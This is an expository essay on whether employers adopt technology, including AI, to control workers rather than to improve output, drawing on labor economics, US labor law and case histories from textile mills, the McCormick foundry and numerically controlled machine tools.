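# When AI Is Deployed for Labor Control Rather Than Capability

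## What it means to use technology for labor control

Labor control is an employer's power over how fast people work, which methods they use, what they earn, and how easily they can refuse an order or organize. Technology can add to that power. Time clocks, assembly lines, satellite trackers in trucks and programs that assign shifts all change what a manager can see or demand, whatever else they do. Historians, economists and labor lawyers have long argued about how often employers adopt technology to gain this control. AI has revived the argument because employers can now buy software that schedules, rates, advises or replaces people in jobs that earlier machines could not affect.

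An employer has a capability motive when it adopts a technology because the technology does the work better, or does it equally well with fewer resources. It has a control motive when it adopts a technology to shift power or income from workers to itself. For example, a hospital that buys scheduling software to fill gaps on the night shift faster has a capability motive, while one that buys the same software to stop nurses from trading shifts among themselves has a control motive.

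Most decisions mix the two motives. The same software serves both, the head of nursing may care about the gaps while the finance director cares about overtime, and whoever signs the contract may never have separated the reasons. The control motive does not require malice. A manager who only wants a smaller wage bill has it to the extent that the saving comes at workers' expense.

If a system pays for itself through lower wages, it does not have to be good at the job. The employer buying it therefore has less reason to check whether it does the job well, or to wait until it does.

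### Worker rents, profit and productivity

An employer can take income from workers without losing them only if the workers earn more than they could elsewhere. Economists call this difference a worker rent. A warehouse worker who earns $25 an hour and whose next best offer is $20 has a rent of $5 an hour. The term is not a judgment about whether the worker deserves the money.

In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) trace rents to bargaining, licensing rules, social norms and efficiency wages, which employers set above the going rate so that workers fear losing their jobs and keep up their effort. They don't count extra pay for hazards or high pay for specialized skills as rents. If a warehouse pays 5 dollars more because the work is dangerous, a worker who leaves loses the extra pay but also avoids the danger, and may be no worse off.

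Profit and productivity can diverge because of rents. Total factor productivity is the output a firm gets from a given amount of labor and capital combined. Profit depends on that productivity, but also on how the employer and the workers divide the proceeds.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 99 | −1 |
| Wages | 60 | 54 | −6 |
| Other costs | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Technology | 0 | 2 | +2 |
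| Profit | 10 | 13 | +3 |
| Wages and profit together | 70 | 67 | −3 |

Profit rises by 3 and wages fall by 6, so the total of the two falls by 3. Lost output accounts for 1 of that, and the price of the software accounts for the other 2. If wages had stayed at 60, profit would have dropped to 7, and an owner who foresaw that would not have bought the software. The owner's entire improvement is therefore a transfer gain, meaning profit that comes from workers' lost income rather than from higher output or lower resource use.

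These figures assume that the same ten people keep working for a tenth less pay. Suppose instead that one of them leaves and the other nine keep their old wage. The firm's books look the same, except that output per worker rises from 10 to 11. The loss to workers is 6 minus whatever the tenth person earns next. If the next job pays 5, that person has lost a rent of 1, and the total comes to 72, more than the 70 at the start. If the next job pays less than 3, the total has still fallen. (This assumes that the next wage is a fair measure of the work's value, as Acemoglu and Restrepo's model also does.) A smaller wage bill therefore proves little, because the change in the total depends on what the displaced worker can earn elsewhere, which is not in the firm's accounts.

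Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that American automation since 1980 has fallen disproportionately on jobs with high rents. They show that the economy can lose when automation saves a lot on rents but little on real costs. Dizikes (2026), in *Study*, an article for MIT News, quotes Acemoglu as saying that many managers might be content to "reduce productivity by 1 percent but increase profits". Dizikes also notes that other kinds of automation raise productivity, and that a firm that gains this way may then hire more people. Acemoglu's complaint is that the good and the not-so-good kinds of automation come together.

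### Three routes, with or without intent

Technology shifts power toward employers in three ways. It lets them watch workers more closely and catch slacking and small evasions. It lets them replace workers who are expensive or organized. It also lets them transfer unwritten knowledge from workers to a machine or an office, so the firm depends less on those workers.

An employer can take any of these routes unintentionally, so motive and effect need separate treatment. Guy and Skott (2005), in *Power-Biased Technological Change and the Rise in Earnings Inequality*, give two cases that show how hard the effects are to separate. In one, trucking companies before the 1980s had only a vague idea where their drivers were, until satellite tracking let them monitor each truck's location and engine. Driving took the same skills as before, but drivers could no longer use slack in the schedule, so the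 tracking changed only the balance of power between company and driver.

Guy and Skott think such clean cases are unusual. Their other example, the bar-code scanner, made it much harder for cashiers to undercharge their friends, and at the same time reduced the skill needed to operate the till. A supermarket that only wanted shorter queues would still have reduced its cashiers' power by installing scanners.

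Skill and power do not always go together. In his 1974 book, Harry Braverman described deskilling (redesigning work so that it needs less of the worker's knowledge and judgment) as a means of disempowering workers and paying them less. Guy and Skott criticize him for conflating skill with power. Deskilled factory workers built powerful industrial unions, while many skilled cooks and musicians have little power.

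The purpose of a technology can also change after a company buys it. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank that favors stronger unions, gives the example of the "black box" recorder in long-haul trucks. Companies first installed it to check that drivers took the rest required by safety rules. Later, one of its main attractions was that it let companies pay drivers only for the time they spent moving cargo. But the recorder could also support a driver's claim for pay by proving that he or she had spent hours queuing at a port. The institute concludes that the balance of power at work determines how a device affects wages, and doubts that the Teamsters, the truckers' union, would have accepted the recorder in the 1950s. The institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, from November 2026, starts from the same view and recommends stronger bargaining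 rights.

This is a reasonable corrective, though it can go too far. Unequal power explains why an employer can use a recorder against drivers, but the recorder makes possible a kind of pay rule that nobody could enforce without it.

Technology can weaken workers' power even when employers don't adopt it for that purpose. In *Robots Replacing Trade Unions*, Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues (2025) assembled data on union membership by region and industry in 15 western European countries from 2002 to 2018. Membership rates fell more in regions with greater exposure to industrial robots, because employment moved from industries with strong unions to industries with weak ones. The researchers found no clear sign of a systematic decline within the industries that automated most. Every robot in the sample could have been installed for ordinary engineering reasons, and union membership could still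 have fallen this way.

Economy-wide figures are no better a guide to motive. Labor's share of American income fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, but this doesn't by itself show that income was transferred away from workers. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) presents a model in which automation can lower labor's share while raising average wages. It estimates that a further fall in the American share would raise average wages, though some sectors might lose.

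Companies can also automate too much without trying to hold down workers' pay. In the model of *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), laid-off workers spend less, and most of the lost sales fall on companies other than the one that laid them off. With ten equal firms, the other nine bear nine tenths of the loss. Each firm ignores the losses it causes its rivals, so all of them automate too much, which hurts their owners as well as workers.

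### What would count as evidence of motive

American labor law has developed a method for this problem because officials must regularly decide why an employer fired or disciplined somebody. In *Intertape Polymer Corp* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the law on union rights, repeated an old observation that employers rarely admit to acting against a union. The Board therefore infers motive from circumstances such as timing, shifting explanations, departures from past practice and unequal treatment, with no fixed formula for combining them.

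The government's lawyers must first show that union activity was a motivating factor in the decision. The employer can then avoid liability by showing that it would have made the same decision anyway. The Board does not try to measure how much each motive contributed.

That second step also works well for technology, where the test is whether the employer would have bought the system if workers' pay and power had stayed the same. In the worked example, the owner would not have bought it, provided that they foresaw the figures. An owner who expected output of 105 and got 99 still had a capability motive, even though the system fell short. The control motive is broader than hostility to unions, however, since an employer with no opinion about unions may automate a job because it pays well.

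Four kinds of evidence bear on the question, and each has an innocent explanation.

The employer's own documents are the most direct evidence of its motive. If managers base a budget request on the union becoming weaker, or write in an email that they look forward to being rid of troublesome staff, labor control is hard to rule out as a motive. Most documents are less explicit. "Labor savings" can mean lower pay for the same work, or fewer hours for the same result, which is a capability reason. One manager's wording also may not have influenced the people who made the decision.

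Advertising is even weaker evidence of why a company bought a technology. The Economic Policy Institute quotes a maker of truck recorders as saying that its product "is like being able to sit next to every one of your drivers". The quote shows what the seller thought would appeal to trucking companies, but not why any particular company bought a recorder.

Timing close to a labor dispute is the second kind of evidence, and courts take it seriously. In *Acumen Capital Partners, LLC v. National Labor Relations Board* (2024), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the firing of an engineer at a Brooklyn office building. A union had asked for an election there on February 3, 2022, and the owner fired the engineer on February 15 for not being vaccinated against Covid. The city did require vaccination, and the engineer was unvaccinated, but the owner had left the rule unenforced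 for seven weeks and refused to look at the confirmation of an appointment for the next day. The judges called timing "a telling consideration" and upheld the Board's finding against the company.

Introducing a new computer system usually takes months, though, while a dismissal can be done in an afternoon. Software that goes live two weeks after a union vote may well have been ordered before anyone signed a union card, so the relevant date is when the employer decided to adopt it. New AI systems can also prompt union drives. Colletta (2026), in *AI is fueling union interest, but only 9% of orgs are ready*, reports research by the law firm Littler on employers who face growing interest in unions because of AI-driven changes to their workforces. In such a workplace, the union drive and the new system would arrive close together even if the employer had bought the system purely for its output.

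The choice of whom to replace can also suggest a reason beyond the work itself, as when software could do several jobs equally well and the employer picks the one with the best pay or the most union members. *Intertape* depended partly on a similar comparison. At a tape factory in Michigan, a union committeeman filed a charge against the company, and a week later a supervisor photographed the machine that he, a union steward and a third employee had been running. The company disciplined the committeeman and the steward for poor cleaning but not the third operator, whose area was clean, according to the supervisor's testimony. The judge who heard the witnesses thought parts of the supervisor's account "fishy" but found no unlawful motive. The National Labor Relations Board reversed the judge on the same record, which shows that such evidence can lead to different conclusions.

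In *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*, Presidente (2022) looks for the same pattern across countries. Industrial robots are more common where unions and labor rights are strong, especially in industries with large sunk costs, meaning money that a firm cannot recover if production stops. A press that stamps car bodies has little use outside a car plant, so a strike there leaves it idle, and workers can bargain for more. Presidente infers that firms buy robots partly to keep workers from claiming a share of the returns, but concedes that country- and industry-level data cannot establish the cause.

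Employers may also automate high-paid jobs for reasons other than labor control. High pay may reflect scarce skill or danger, and automating such a job reduces the need for that skill or workers' exposure to that danger. Well-paid union jobs may also be concentrated in big plants with repetitive work, where a robot would be worth installing at any wage.

The last kind of evidence is that an employer keeps a system that performs worse. An employer interested only in capability would cancel the contract after seeing the 99 in the worked example. One that keeps paying for the software is presumably getting something else from it, and lower wages are an obvious possibility. But an employer may also keep the system because performance often dips while staff learn to use it, because the contract runs for years, or because managers dislike admitting a mistake. People may also disagree about which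 system is worse, as when one helpline answers every call adequately and another answers half of them well. If the employer measured performance, saw the decline, and kept the system after the learning period and the contract had both ended, most of the innocent explanations are ruled out. An employer that never measured performance may have been indifferent to quality, or may just have assumed that the new system worked.

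## Factory discipline in the Industrial Revolution

The longest-running dispute about control and technology concerns the British textile mills of the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. The mills brought in powered machines and strict rules at roughly the same time, so it is hard to tell which made them profitable.

### Work before the factory

Before the mills, many European manufacturing workers worked at home under the putting-out system. A merchant supplied the raw material, the household spun or wove it, and the merchant paid by the piece. *Factory Discipline* (Clark, 2003) describes their working week. They handed in their work and collected their pay on Saturday, rested on Sunday, and often took Monday off as well, known as honoring "St. Monday". They gradually returned to work over the next day or two and worked hardest at the end of the week, sometimes through Friday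 night. Merchants charged a fee to anyone who kept the material too long, but a weaver who took no work for a week paid nothing.

As machines grew larger, many workers rented one in a shared workshop. In the 1840s a knitting frame worth 120 shillings rented for a shilling a week, a gross return to its owner of about 43 percent a year. The rent was the same however little the knitter produced, so the owner earned as much from slow workers as from fast ones. One lock manufacturer kept a workshop of 200 people open 16 hours a day and let them come and go as they pleased.

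These workers controlled their hours but were not independent in other ways. Maxine Berg (1988), in *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up*, notes that merchants often used debt to bind home workers to them. In 1655 the nailmakers of the English Midlands called the ironmongers who ran their lives "Egyptian Taskmasters". Where labor was scarce, as in the early Lancashire cotton trade, conditions were better and workers had some power over the middlemen.

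In the factory, workers lost their freedom over their hours, and employers decided when they worked and how they behaved. Between 1805 and 1813, one cotton mill fined its workers for looking out of the window, for dancing, and in one case for "Terrifying S. Pearson with her ugly face". In Belfast in the 1890s, 21 of 32 linen mills locked out pieceworkers who came a few minutes late. Clark finds this puzzling because pieceworkers who talk or come late already lose pay by producing less, so it is unclear what the employer gained by fining them too.

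### Marglin's argument

The economist Stephen Marglin argued in *What Do Bosses Do?* (1974) that employers divided up work and built factories because this gave them control of production and a larger share of the product. He held that neither change was technically superior to what it replaced. Historians still dispute his explanation.

Adam Smith claimed that splitting a job into small tasks makes workers more dexterous, saves the time they lose switching tasks, and encourages inventions. Marglin's argument begins by dismissing these advantages. In Berg's account of the argument, merchants kept to themselves the knowledge of where to buy materials and how to sell the product. A weaver who knew only weaving needed a merchant to connect that work with everybody else's, and the merchant could charge for doing so. In *Knowledge and Power* (1984), Marglin put the claim more mildly, saying that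 the detailed division of labor owed more to the control it gave capitalists than to any efficiency that benefited the population as a whole.

Merchants controlled the product but not the pace of work. *The Origins and Functions of Hierarchy in Capitalist Production* explains why this became a problem. As trade grew in the eighteenth century, wages rose, and workers took part of the gain as time off. The time off made sense for workers but was ruinous for merchants who wanted more cloth. People working at home could also sell some of the material, or wet the wool to make it weigh more.

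Merchants first relied on the law to control home workers. In 1749 Parliament gave those in the woolen trade 21 days to finish and return their work, and in 1777 it cut this to eight. Another act of 1777 allowed searches of a worker's home on mere suspicion of theft, and required the worker to prove that suspicious goods had been obtained honestly. These laws were hard to enforce across scattered villages, but in a factory an overseer could watch both the workers' hours and the yarn.

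Marglin argues that the profit in some early factories must have come from supervision, because their machines were no better than those in the cottages. Wool spinners in both places used the jenny, a hand-powered frame that spins many threads at once. Benjamin Gott of Yorkshire never used power in his spinning and weaving rooms in 25 years of business, and apparently made a satisfactory profit. Some employers gathered 150 or 200 handlooms in one shed.

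One spinning machine also failed without discipline. John Wyatt and Lewis Paul invented it about thirty years before Richard Arkwright's famous machine. When Wyatt visited a mill using their invention in 1743, it seldom had enough workers to run more than four of its frames. The manager hung up handkerchiefs as prizes for the girls who spun the most. The venture failed, while Arkwright succeeded with a machine that one historian thought differed only in "trifling" ways. Andrew Ure, a nineteenth-century champion of the factory, said Arkwright's real achievement was to impose a code of discipline.

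This is suggestive, but Marglin admits that the reasons for the failure are obscure, and no model of the earlier machine survives. The frames might have sat idle because workers were unruly, or because the machine's output earned too little to cover the wages needed to attract them.

Marglin accepts that factories produced more, but argues that discipline gave "a larger output in return for a greater input of labour", which economists do not count as a gain in efficiency. Stopping theft only changed how the output was divided.

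### The case for machines and for lower transaction costs

The historian David Landes replied in *What Do Bosses Really Do?* (1986) by asking why, if employers make so much money, workers don't hire the machines and the expertise and make the money themselves. An employer who contributed nothing should have lost out to groups of weavers who worked without one.

Landes argues that employers lasted because they lowered costs. A manufacturer who divides up a job can pay for skill only for the tasks that need it. Berg cites an eighteenth-century account of button making in Birmingham, where a man stamped the buttons and a child put them in place. With the child's help, the man could stamp at least twice as many. The child earned a penny or two a day, and the man earned 14 to 18 pence. Berg thinks Landes has the stronger argument in this exchange, but adds that employers got the children's dexterity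 without paying for it as a skill.

Landes agrees with Marglin that employers wanted more control over work, but argues that factories could not beat putting-out until powered machinery saved enough money. Putting-out was cheap because families could live partly off the land, they often owned their tools, and the merchant had few fixed costs to cover in a slump. Landes also questions how far the wool workshops used cottage methods. In the West Country they were almost always attached to processes that needed power or heat, and their jennies had eighty spindles, more than a home worker could afford. Gott, too, used steam to prepare the wool and finish the cloth. Marglin replies that these were normally separate trades, so Gott could have left the spinning and weaving to cottage workers but chose not to.

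Arkwright's water frame, Landes's strongest example, may not have needed water power, the supposed reason it had to be in a mill. Berg quotes the historian R. L. Hills, who noted that the original design was small and had a handle, and that a replica in London's Science Museum spins beautifully. Hills suspected that Arkwright licensed it only in units of a thousand spindles because cottagers would otherwise have copied it at home, making the patent worthless. If so, a business decision tied the machine to the mill. Arkwright would have been trying to control the invention and not the spinners, but his decision would still fit Marglin's broader claim that owners shaped the technology to suit the factory.

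Berg criticizes Marglin for concentrating on the factory building and the overseer and neglecting the machine. Marx saw machinery as a weapon against strikes, and by the time he wrote, employers had already used the self-acting mule, an automatic spinning machine, in that way.

The economist Oliver Williamson argued that the factory reduced transaction costs, a third explanation for its rise. These are the costs of arranging and policing an exchange rather than making the product. *The Coevolution of Technology and Organization* (Langlois, 1994) describes his view that the factory lowered them by preventing theft, making quality easier to check, and keeping material flowing from one worker to the next. In this explanation too, organization mattered more than machines, but the gain was a real saving.

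The two sides therefore interpret the same thefts differently. If a weaver sells a shilling's worth of the merchant's yarn, the yarn still exists, so preventing the sale moves a shilling back to the merchant. The real savings come from avoiding the expense of searches and prosecutions and the material spoiled in hiding the theft. Either way, theft may not have mattered much. Langlois reports that another historian, S. R. H. Jones, doubts it did and notes that merchants already allowed for it by paying less. Workshops appeared for especially valuable materials such as Spanish wool, but there were few others while putting-out flourished.

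### Clark's evidence on effort and pay

Clark puts numbers on the rival explanations. A common one is that a mill with many connected tasks needs everybody present at once. To test this, Clark imagines two weaving mills in which each worker works 66 hours a week. The first keeps strict hours. The second stays open for about 79 hours, lets people come and go, and stores enough half-finished cloth to keep everyone supplied. The extra supervision, fuel and stock would cost the second mill only about 3 percent of its wage bill.

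Yet factory workers earned about 17 percent more per unit of output than home or workshop workers doing the same work with the same techniques. Savings of 3 percent cannot explain why employers paid so much more for discipline.

The potteries support the same conclusion. A piece of pottery could pass through 29 workers, so absences should have been at least as disruptive as in a weaving mill. But potters had little expensive machinery, and they kept their freedom over hours well into the twentieth century. Pin factories, which had 14 separate steps and used simple hand tools, also let workers come and go, and more than half stayed away on Mondays.

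According to Clark, discipline made people work more. Weekly pay was about 60 percent higher in the factories than outside them. Since pay per unit of output was only 17 percent higher, the factory worker must have produced about a third more each week (1.6 divided by 1.17 is 1.37). Clark concludes that people who kept to the traditional pattern would have worked 45 to 53 hours a week in the mills, where employers demanded 60 to 70. The 45 to 53 hour estimate appears to follow from the one-third estimate, so it is not separate evidence for it.

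The extra work was valuable because the machines were expensive. A loom costs its owner the same whether it produces 48 pieces a week or 64, so the cost per piece falls as output rises. Clark estimates that this would let a disciplined weaving mill pay up to 25 percent more per unit. That estimate looks high, because Clark also puts capital costs in power weaving at 35 percent of wages in 1840, and on that figure alone a third more output would support a premium of only about 13 percent. Reaching 25 percent would require other costs that also stay fixed as output rises. Still, the cost of the machines explains why weavers had to keep strict hours while potters did not.

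The fines for lateness were also far larger than the harm it caused, which makes sense if their purpose was to change behavior. A weaver who came five minutes late might lose two hours' pay. Clark calculates that a mill could have covered the cost of staying open later for its latecomers by charging them nine minutes' pay for each hour they were late, even if they were only a tenth of the workforce.

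A weaver who wanted the higher income could, in principle, have worked longer without an overseer, and a mill could have set a weekly quota or charged rent for the loom. Sheffield cutlery grinders paid such rents, for power as well as space, until at least the 1890s. Clark suggests that workers accepted factory discipline because they found it hard to make themselves work steadily. Starting five minutes late has almost no effect on the week's pay, and neither do the next five minutes, much as one more bite makes no visible difference to a dieter. The factory removed the temptation to put off work. Workers disliked the discipline but stayed for the money, and Clark concludes that they were "in no sense exploited". Clark calls the self-control explanation speculation, and it is the weakest part of the account.

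### Testing the accounts

If control was enough to make a factory profitable, as Marglin argues, disciplined factories should have spread before powered machines did. Some employers did run unpowered factories for decades, which is hard to reconcile with Landes's emphasis on powered machines. But the history of handloom weaving that Marglin quotes describes the sheds as "never anything like the predominant form". Clark reports that employers in handloom weaving and frame knitting tried the factory system but failed with it until power arrived. Many unpowered "factories" were rented workshops with hardly any rules, so the existence of a weaving shed doesn't prove that anyone was supervising the weavers. The evidence favors Landes on why factories succeeded, but not on whether employers wanted control.

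The wage figures are stronger evidence against Marglin's argument. A factory that profited mainly by taking income from its workers should have paid less per piece, but the mills paid more. Better machines can't explain the difference, since Clark compares people using the same techniques. Employers also had to compete for labor, at least by 1838, when a Manchester cotton worker had 100 or more possible employers within walking distance of home.

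The 60 percent gain in weekly pay may still make factory work look better than it was. Many home workers also farmed, so weaving was only part of their income. Those who chose the mills may have been unusually willing to work long hours. Some early mill workers had no choice. Landes describes a country mill that used parish apprentices, poor children whom the local authorities had bound to an employer. The firm that bought the mill offered them their freedom because they were more trouble than they were worth, and they sang revolutionary songs as they marched to work.

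A rise in output per hour could come from Landes's machines or from a faster pace of work, but longer hours should not cause one. Clark's main figures are weekly, so they cannot separate longer hours from a faster pace. Some small British experiments from the early twentieth century show that restrictions on workers can raise output per hour without any improvement in equipment. Eight pieceworkers on fixed hours produced 7.6 percent more on days when their employer imposed silence. In another experiment, ten workers took turns working alone, and each produced 36.4 percent more in isolation. The workers disliked both arrangements.

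An invented example separates the possibilities. Suppose a loom costs its owner 24 shillings a week.

| | Hours a week | Pieces a week | Pieces an hour | Loom cost per piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 48 | 48 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Longer hours | 64 | 64 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Faster pace | 48 | 54 | 1.13 | 0.44 |
| Better loom at the same price | 48 | 64 | 1.33 | 0.38 |

Longer hours and the better loom produce the same amount of cloth each week at the same loom cost per piece, but with longer hours the weaver works 16 more hours a week. The faster pace raises output per hour, as a better loom would, but it tires the weaver more. Only the better loom is an improvement in technique, because it yields more cloth for the same time and exertion.

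Marglin was right that higher output does not prove a method is better, but he was wrong to say that discipline had nothing to do with efficiency, because getting more cloth from each loom saves capital. The mill's accounts show whether that saving was worth the weaver's lost time only if the weaver was free to refuse and the wage fully made up for the loss.

Mill owners wanted control over their workers' time. By Clark's figures, they paid workers for this control and profited by keeping machines in use more, not by lowering pay. Labor control therefore does not always produce a transfer gain. It also spread unevenly, because employers imposed it where idle equipment was expensive but let potters continue to take Mondays off.

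## Machines brought in to weaken skilled workers

Mill owners used fines and locked gates to control when people worked, but skilled workers still had bargaining power because few other people could do their jobs. Some employers bought machines to try to weaken that power.

Such purchases are central to the theory of deskilling that Harry Braverman, a former metalworker, set out in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Skilled workers both plan a job and carry it out, and Braverman argued that managers under capitalism keep separating the two. They learn what the workers know, move the planning to an office, and send back instructions detailed enough for lower-paid workers to follow. The method came from Frederick Taylor, an engineer who promoted "scientific management" around 1900. Machines make it more effective because they are harder for workers to ignore than written instructions. If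 the theory is right, managers buy machines partly to gain this control, and workers should have less skill and less power after the machines arrive.

### The self-acting mule

The spinning mule made much of Lancashire's cotton yarn. Its carriage, which held several hundred spindles, rolled out a few feet to stretch and twist the threads, then rolled back while the spindles wound the new yarn. By the 1820s an engine or water wheel usually drove the carriage out, but winding still took skill. The spinner, nearly always a man, pushed the carriage back by hand while he guided the threads with a wire and controlled the speed of the spindles, so that the yarn built up evenly. He also hired and paid assistants called piecers, who joined broken threads.

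Ure, in *The philosophy of manufactures* (1835), describes how mill owners near Manchester, faced with a strike by their spinners, asked the engineer Richard Roberts to invent a spinning mule that would do the winding by itself. Roberts patented one in 1825 and a better one in 1830. Ure called it "a creation destined to restore order among the industrious classes" and thought strikers brought such inventions on themselves.

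This is unusually direct evidence of a control motive, but it comes from an enthusiast who wanted readers to believe that strikes were self-defeating. The owners also had an ordinary reason to want the machine, since an engine could push a longer carriage, with more spindles, than a man could.

The economic historian William Lazonick examined the results in a 1979 article. The new machine took over most of the winding, so owners could have handed it to women or boys at lower pay. Most of them kept adult men, now called minders, even though the job had lost much of the skill that had created the spinner's position. The minders went on recruiting, supervising and paying the piecers. Lazonick argues that this suited the owners because minders on piece rates had a strong incentive to drive the piecers hard, which saved the mill the cost of an overseer.

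In 1986 the historian Mary Freifeld disputed how much skill the machine had replaced. Freifeld argued that it was less automatic than its name suggested, and that the minder had to keep adjusting the winding as the yarn built up. If so, the owners kept the men partly because they still needed them.

Either way, the spinners did not become docile. Beatrice and Sidney Webb, the early historians of British unions, thought spinners' unions before 1850 were short-lived and had little influence on wages. Later historians see more continuity, but the unions were clearly stronger in the second half of the century, when the self-acting mule was common. Two negotiated lists of piece rates, one centered on Bolton for fine yarn and the other on Oldham for coarse, came to set most spinners' earnings. Holbrook-Jones (1979), in a thesis on British textile, coal and engineering workers between 1850 and 1914,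 argues that craft unionism depended less on the nature of the skill than on the strategy a union chose to protect its members, an argument that fits the minders well.

Lancashire kept its mules long after mills elsewhere had changed to the ring frame, a simpler spinning machine that needed less skill. Leunig, in *New Answers To Old Questions*, finds that this had more to do with customers than with the power of the mule minders. Lancashire made far more fine yarn than other countries and exported a lot of yarn, and mules suited both trades better. American mills may have been different. The outline for Vanderbilt University's course *Labor in the Age of Big Business* uses textiles as its case study of early deskilling by managers, and contrasts militant mule spinners with ring spinners who were unskilled, powerless and often children. The ring frame could therefore have been useful against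 a union in America, even though Lancashire owners had mostly commercial reasons to avoid it.

### McCormick's molding machines

Molders at the McCormick reaper works in Chicago made molds for iron castings by packing damp sand around a pattern. The work took judgment, because badly packed sand spoiled the casting. In the mid-1880s the company bought machines that packed the sand with compressed air, and it had unskilled workers run them.

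The political theorist Langdon Winner made the episode famous in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), where he says the machines cost an estimated $500,000 and were largely untested. Cyrus McCormick II was fighting the National Union of Iron Molders at the time and saw the machines as a way to "weed out the bad element among the men", meaning the skilled workers who had organized the union. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost than the old method. The company abandoned them after three years, but by then it had destroyed the union.

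According to this account, the company paid half a million dollars and accepted worse parts to get rid of some of its employees. Clearer examples of a control motive are hard to find, which is one reason to examine this one carefully.

The quotation about the "bad element" is the strongest evidence because it contains the owner's stated reason. The abandonment of the machines is much weaker evidence. An owner who only wanted to break the union would drop them once it was gone, but an owner who expected better castings would also drop them after finding that they didn't work, and three years is plausible in either case. To tell the two apart, we would need to know when managers first realized that the castings were bad and what they said to each other about it.

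The price doesn't settle why the company bought the machines either, because the purchase could have looked sensible beforehand to somebody who expected them to work well. Suppose, for illustration, that a skilled molder cost the company $900 a year. Then $500,000 equals the wages of about 185 molders over the three years that the machines lasted, or about 56 over ten years, and the company may well have expected ten years of use. In either case, it also had to pay the unskilled replacements.

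Nearly everything in the story depends on one historian, Robert Ozanne. Winner takes it from Ozanne's 1967 company history, *A Century of Labor-Management Relations at McCormick and International Harvester*, and later writers seem to have repeated it much more often than they have rechecked it. Nobody appears to have refuted Ozanne, but the other famous example in Winner's essay shows the risk of relying on a single account. Winner, following a biography of the New York planner Robert Moses, says Moses built low bridges over the Long Island parkways to keep out buses and the poor people who rode them. In 1999 the sociologist Bernward Joerges pointed out the rules already barred buses from those parkways, so the bridges need not have had that purpose.

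The history of other foundries gives Ozanne some indirect support. *The Rocky Road to Mass Production* (2000) finds that mechanization changed American foundries slowly and only to a limited extent between 1890 and 1940, despite its success in some parts of the industry. If molding was still hard to mechanize then, an early machine could plausibly have performed poorly in 1885. But the same history also makes it more likely that introducing the machine was an honest mistake.

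Winner says the episode makes no sense apart from the police repression of Chicago's labor movement and the Haymarket bombing of 1886, so it would be wrong to credit the union's defeat to the machines alone. Machine-trade employers elsewhere later combined technology with other methods too. According to *Employers Unions and American Exceptionalism*, new machinery threatened craftsmen's position in the early twentieth century, and many employers won the resulting conflicts through open-shop policies, under which they refused to deal with unions. Some influential businessmen argued for cooperating with unions instead.

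McCormick's victory lasted a long time but eventually ended. Spectre's *What Happened at Harvester?* describes the company as notoriously antiunion through the first half of the twentieth century. But from the 1930s its workers, with Communist Party support, turned the plants into strongholds of a radical union, the United Farm Equipment Workers.

### Two ways to automate a machine tool

Numerical control has a much fuller record, mostly because the historian David Noble interviewed the engineers and read their files. Machine tools such as lathes and milling machines cut metal parts. Until the middle of the twentieth century, a machinist ran each one by hand, choosing how fast the metal turned and how quickly the cutter moved through it. Those choices set the rate of production. Machinists often held it down, which was called pacing, because finishing too quickly could lead to lower piece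 rates or layoffs. In *Social choice in machine design*, Noble (1979) repeats a story from a sociologist who worked in such a shop in the 1940s. The superintendent demanded 25 or 30 parts by eleven o'clock, and a workmate said that what he wanted and what he was going to get were two different things.

A car plant could build a special machine to make the same part a million times. But machine tools mostly made small batches of different parts, so an automatic machine tool needed a program that the shop could change. Engineers found two ways to make the program.

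With record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements. Playing back the tape made the machine repeat them. In 1947, General Electric demonstrated a system accurate to a thousandth of an inch.

With numerical control, nobody had to make a first part. A programmer used the engineering drawing to describe the part mathematically, worked out the cutter's path, and broke it down into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. *Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011; first published in 1984) compares the two methods to a player piano, whose best rolls recorded a pianist's performance, and a Jacquard loom, whose punched cards came from a design that somebody had worked out square by square on graph paper.

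Record-playback was also meant to save on skilled labor. One of its promoters at General Electric called it a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists", since a single good tape could replace many of the others. But a machinist had to make a new tape for every new part and every change to an old one. The shop would therefore always depend on some machinists, while numerical control offered a way to do without them.

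John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades, came up with the idea for numerical control and sold it to the Air Force in 1949. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology did most of the research and showed a working milling machine in 1952. Companies were not eager to buy. In 1955, when the only complete machine was still in the MIT laboratory, the Air Force agreed to pay for more than 100 of them in its contractors' factories. It spent at least $62 million on the technology over ten years. General Electric's record-playback project ran out of money, and the company moved the project's engineers to other work.

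### The evidence that managers wanted control

According to Noble, General Electric's engineers remembered customers' objections to record-playback. One visitor to a demonstration said he wanted a machine to "do what I say, not what I do". The remark was partly about capability, because a recording could never do more than a machinist could, and partly about who gave the orders. Earl Troup, who worked on selling both systems, explained that record-playback left speeds and output to the machinist, while numerical control let management set them, "and why shouldn't we have control over it?" Another engineer, Orrin Livingston, said managers liked numerical control because they could write down what they wanted without having to argue.

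These interviews took place about thirty years after the events, and people can misremember. One General Electric manager said the company stopped promoting record-playback in 1949 after accepting a multi-million-dollar order for numerical control, but MIT did not have a machine to show until 1952.

Documents from the time support the engineers' recollections. After the MIT demonstration, a director of the toolmaker Warner and Swasey wrote that his industry had to make its machines automatic because of the high cost of labor, the shortage of mechanics, and labor's "tendency to 'slow down'". A consultant at Arthur D. Little welcomed "emancipation from human workers". Parsons wanted a simple way of entering data partly because it would help to establish a lower wage classification for operators, which is an explicit hope for a transfer gain. He also kept the project secret from the autoworkers'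 union in his shop. MIT's engineers reportedly preferred law students to machinists as operators, because machinists did not trust the numbers and tinkered with the machine.

General Electric's project began in Schenectady, New York, soon after the union clearly won a strike in 1946. Machinists led the union, and the company's engineers' association had opposed the strike. These facts don't prove why the engineers chose their project, but Lowell Holmes, who ran it, recalled being inspired by a magazine article called "Machines Without Men", which praised machines for never demanding higher wages.

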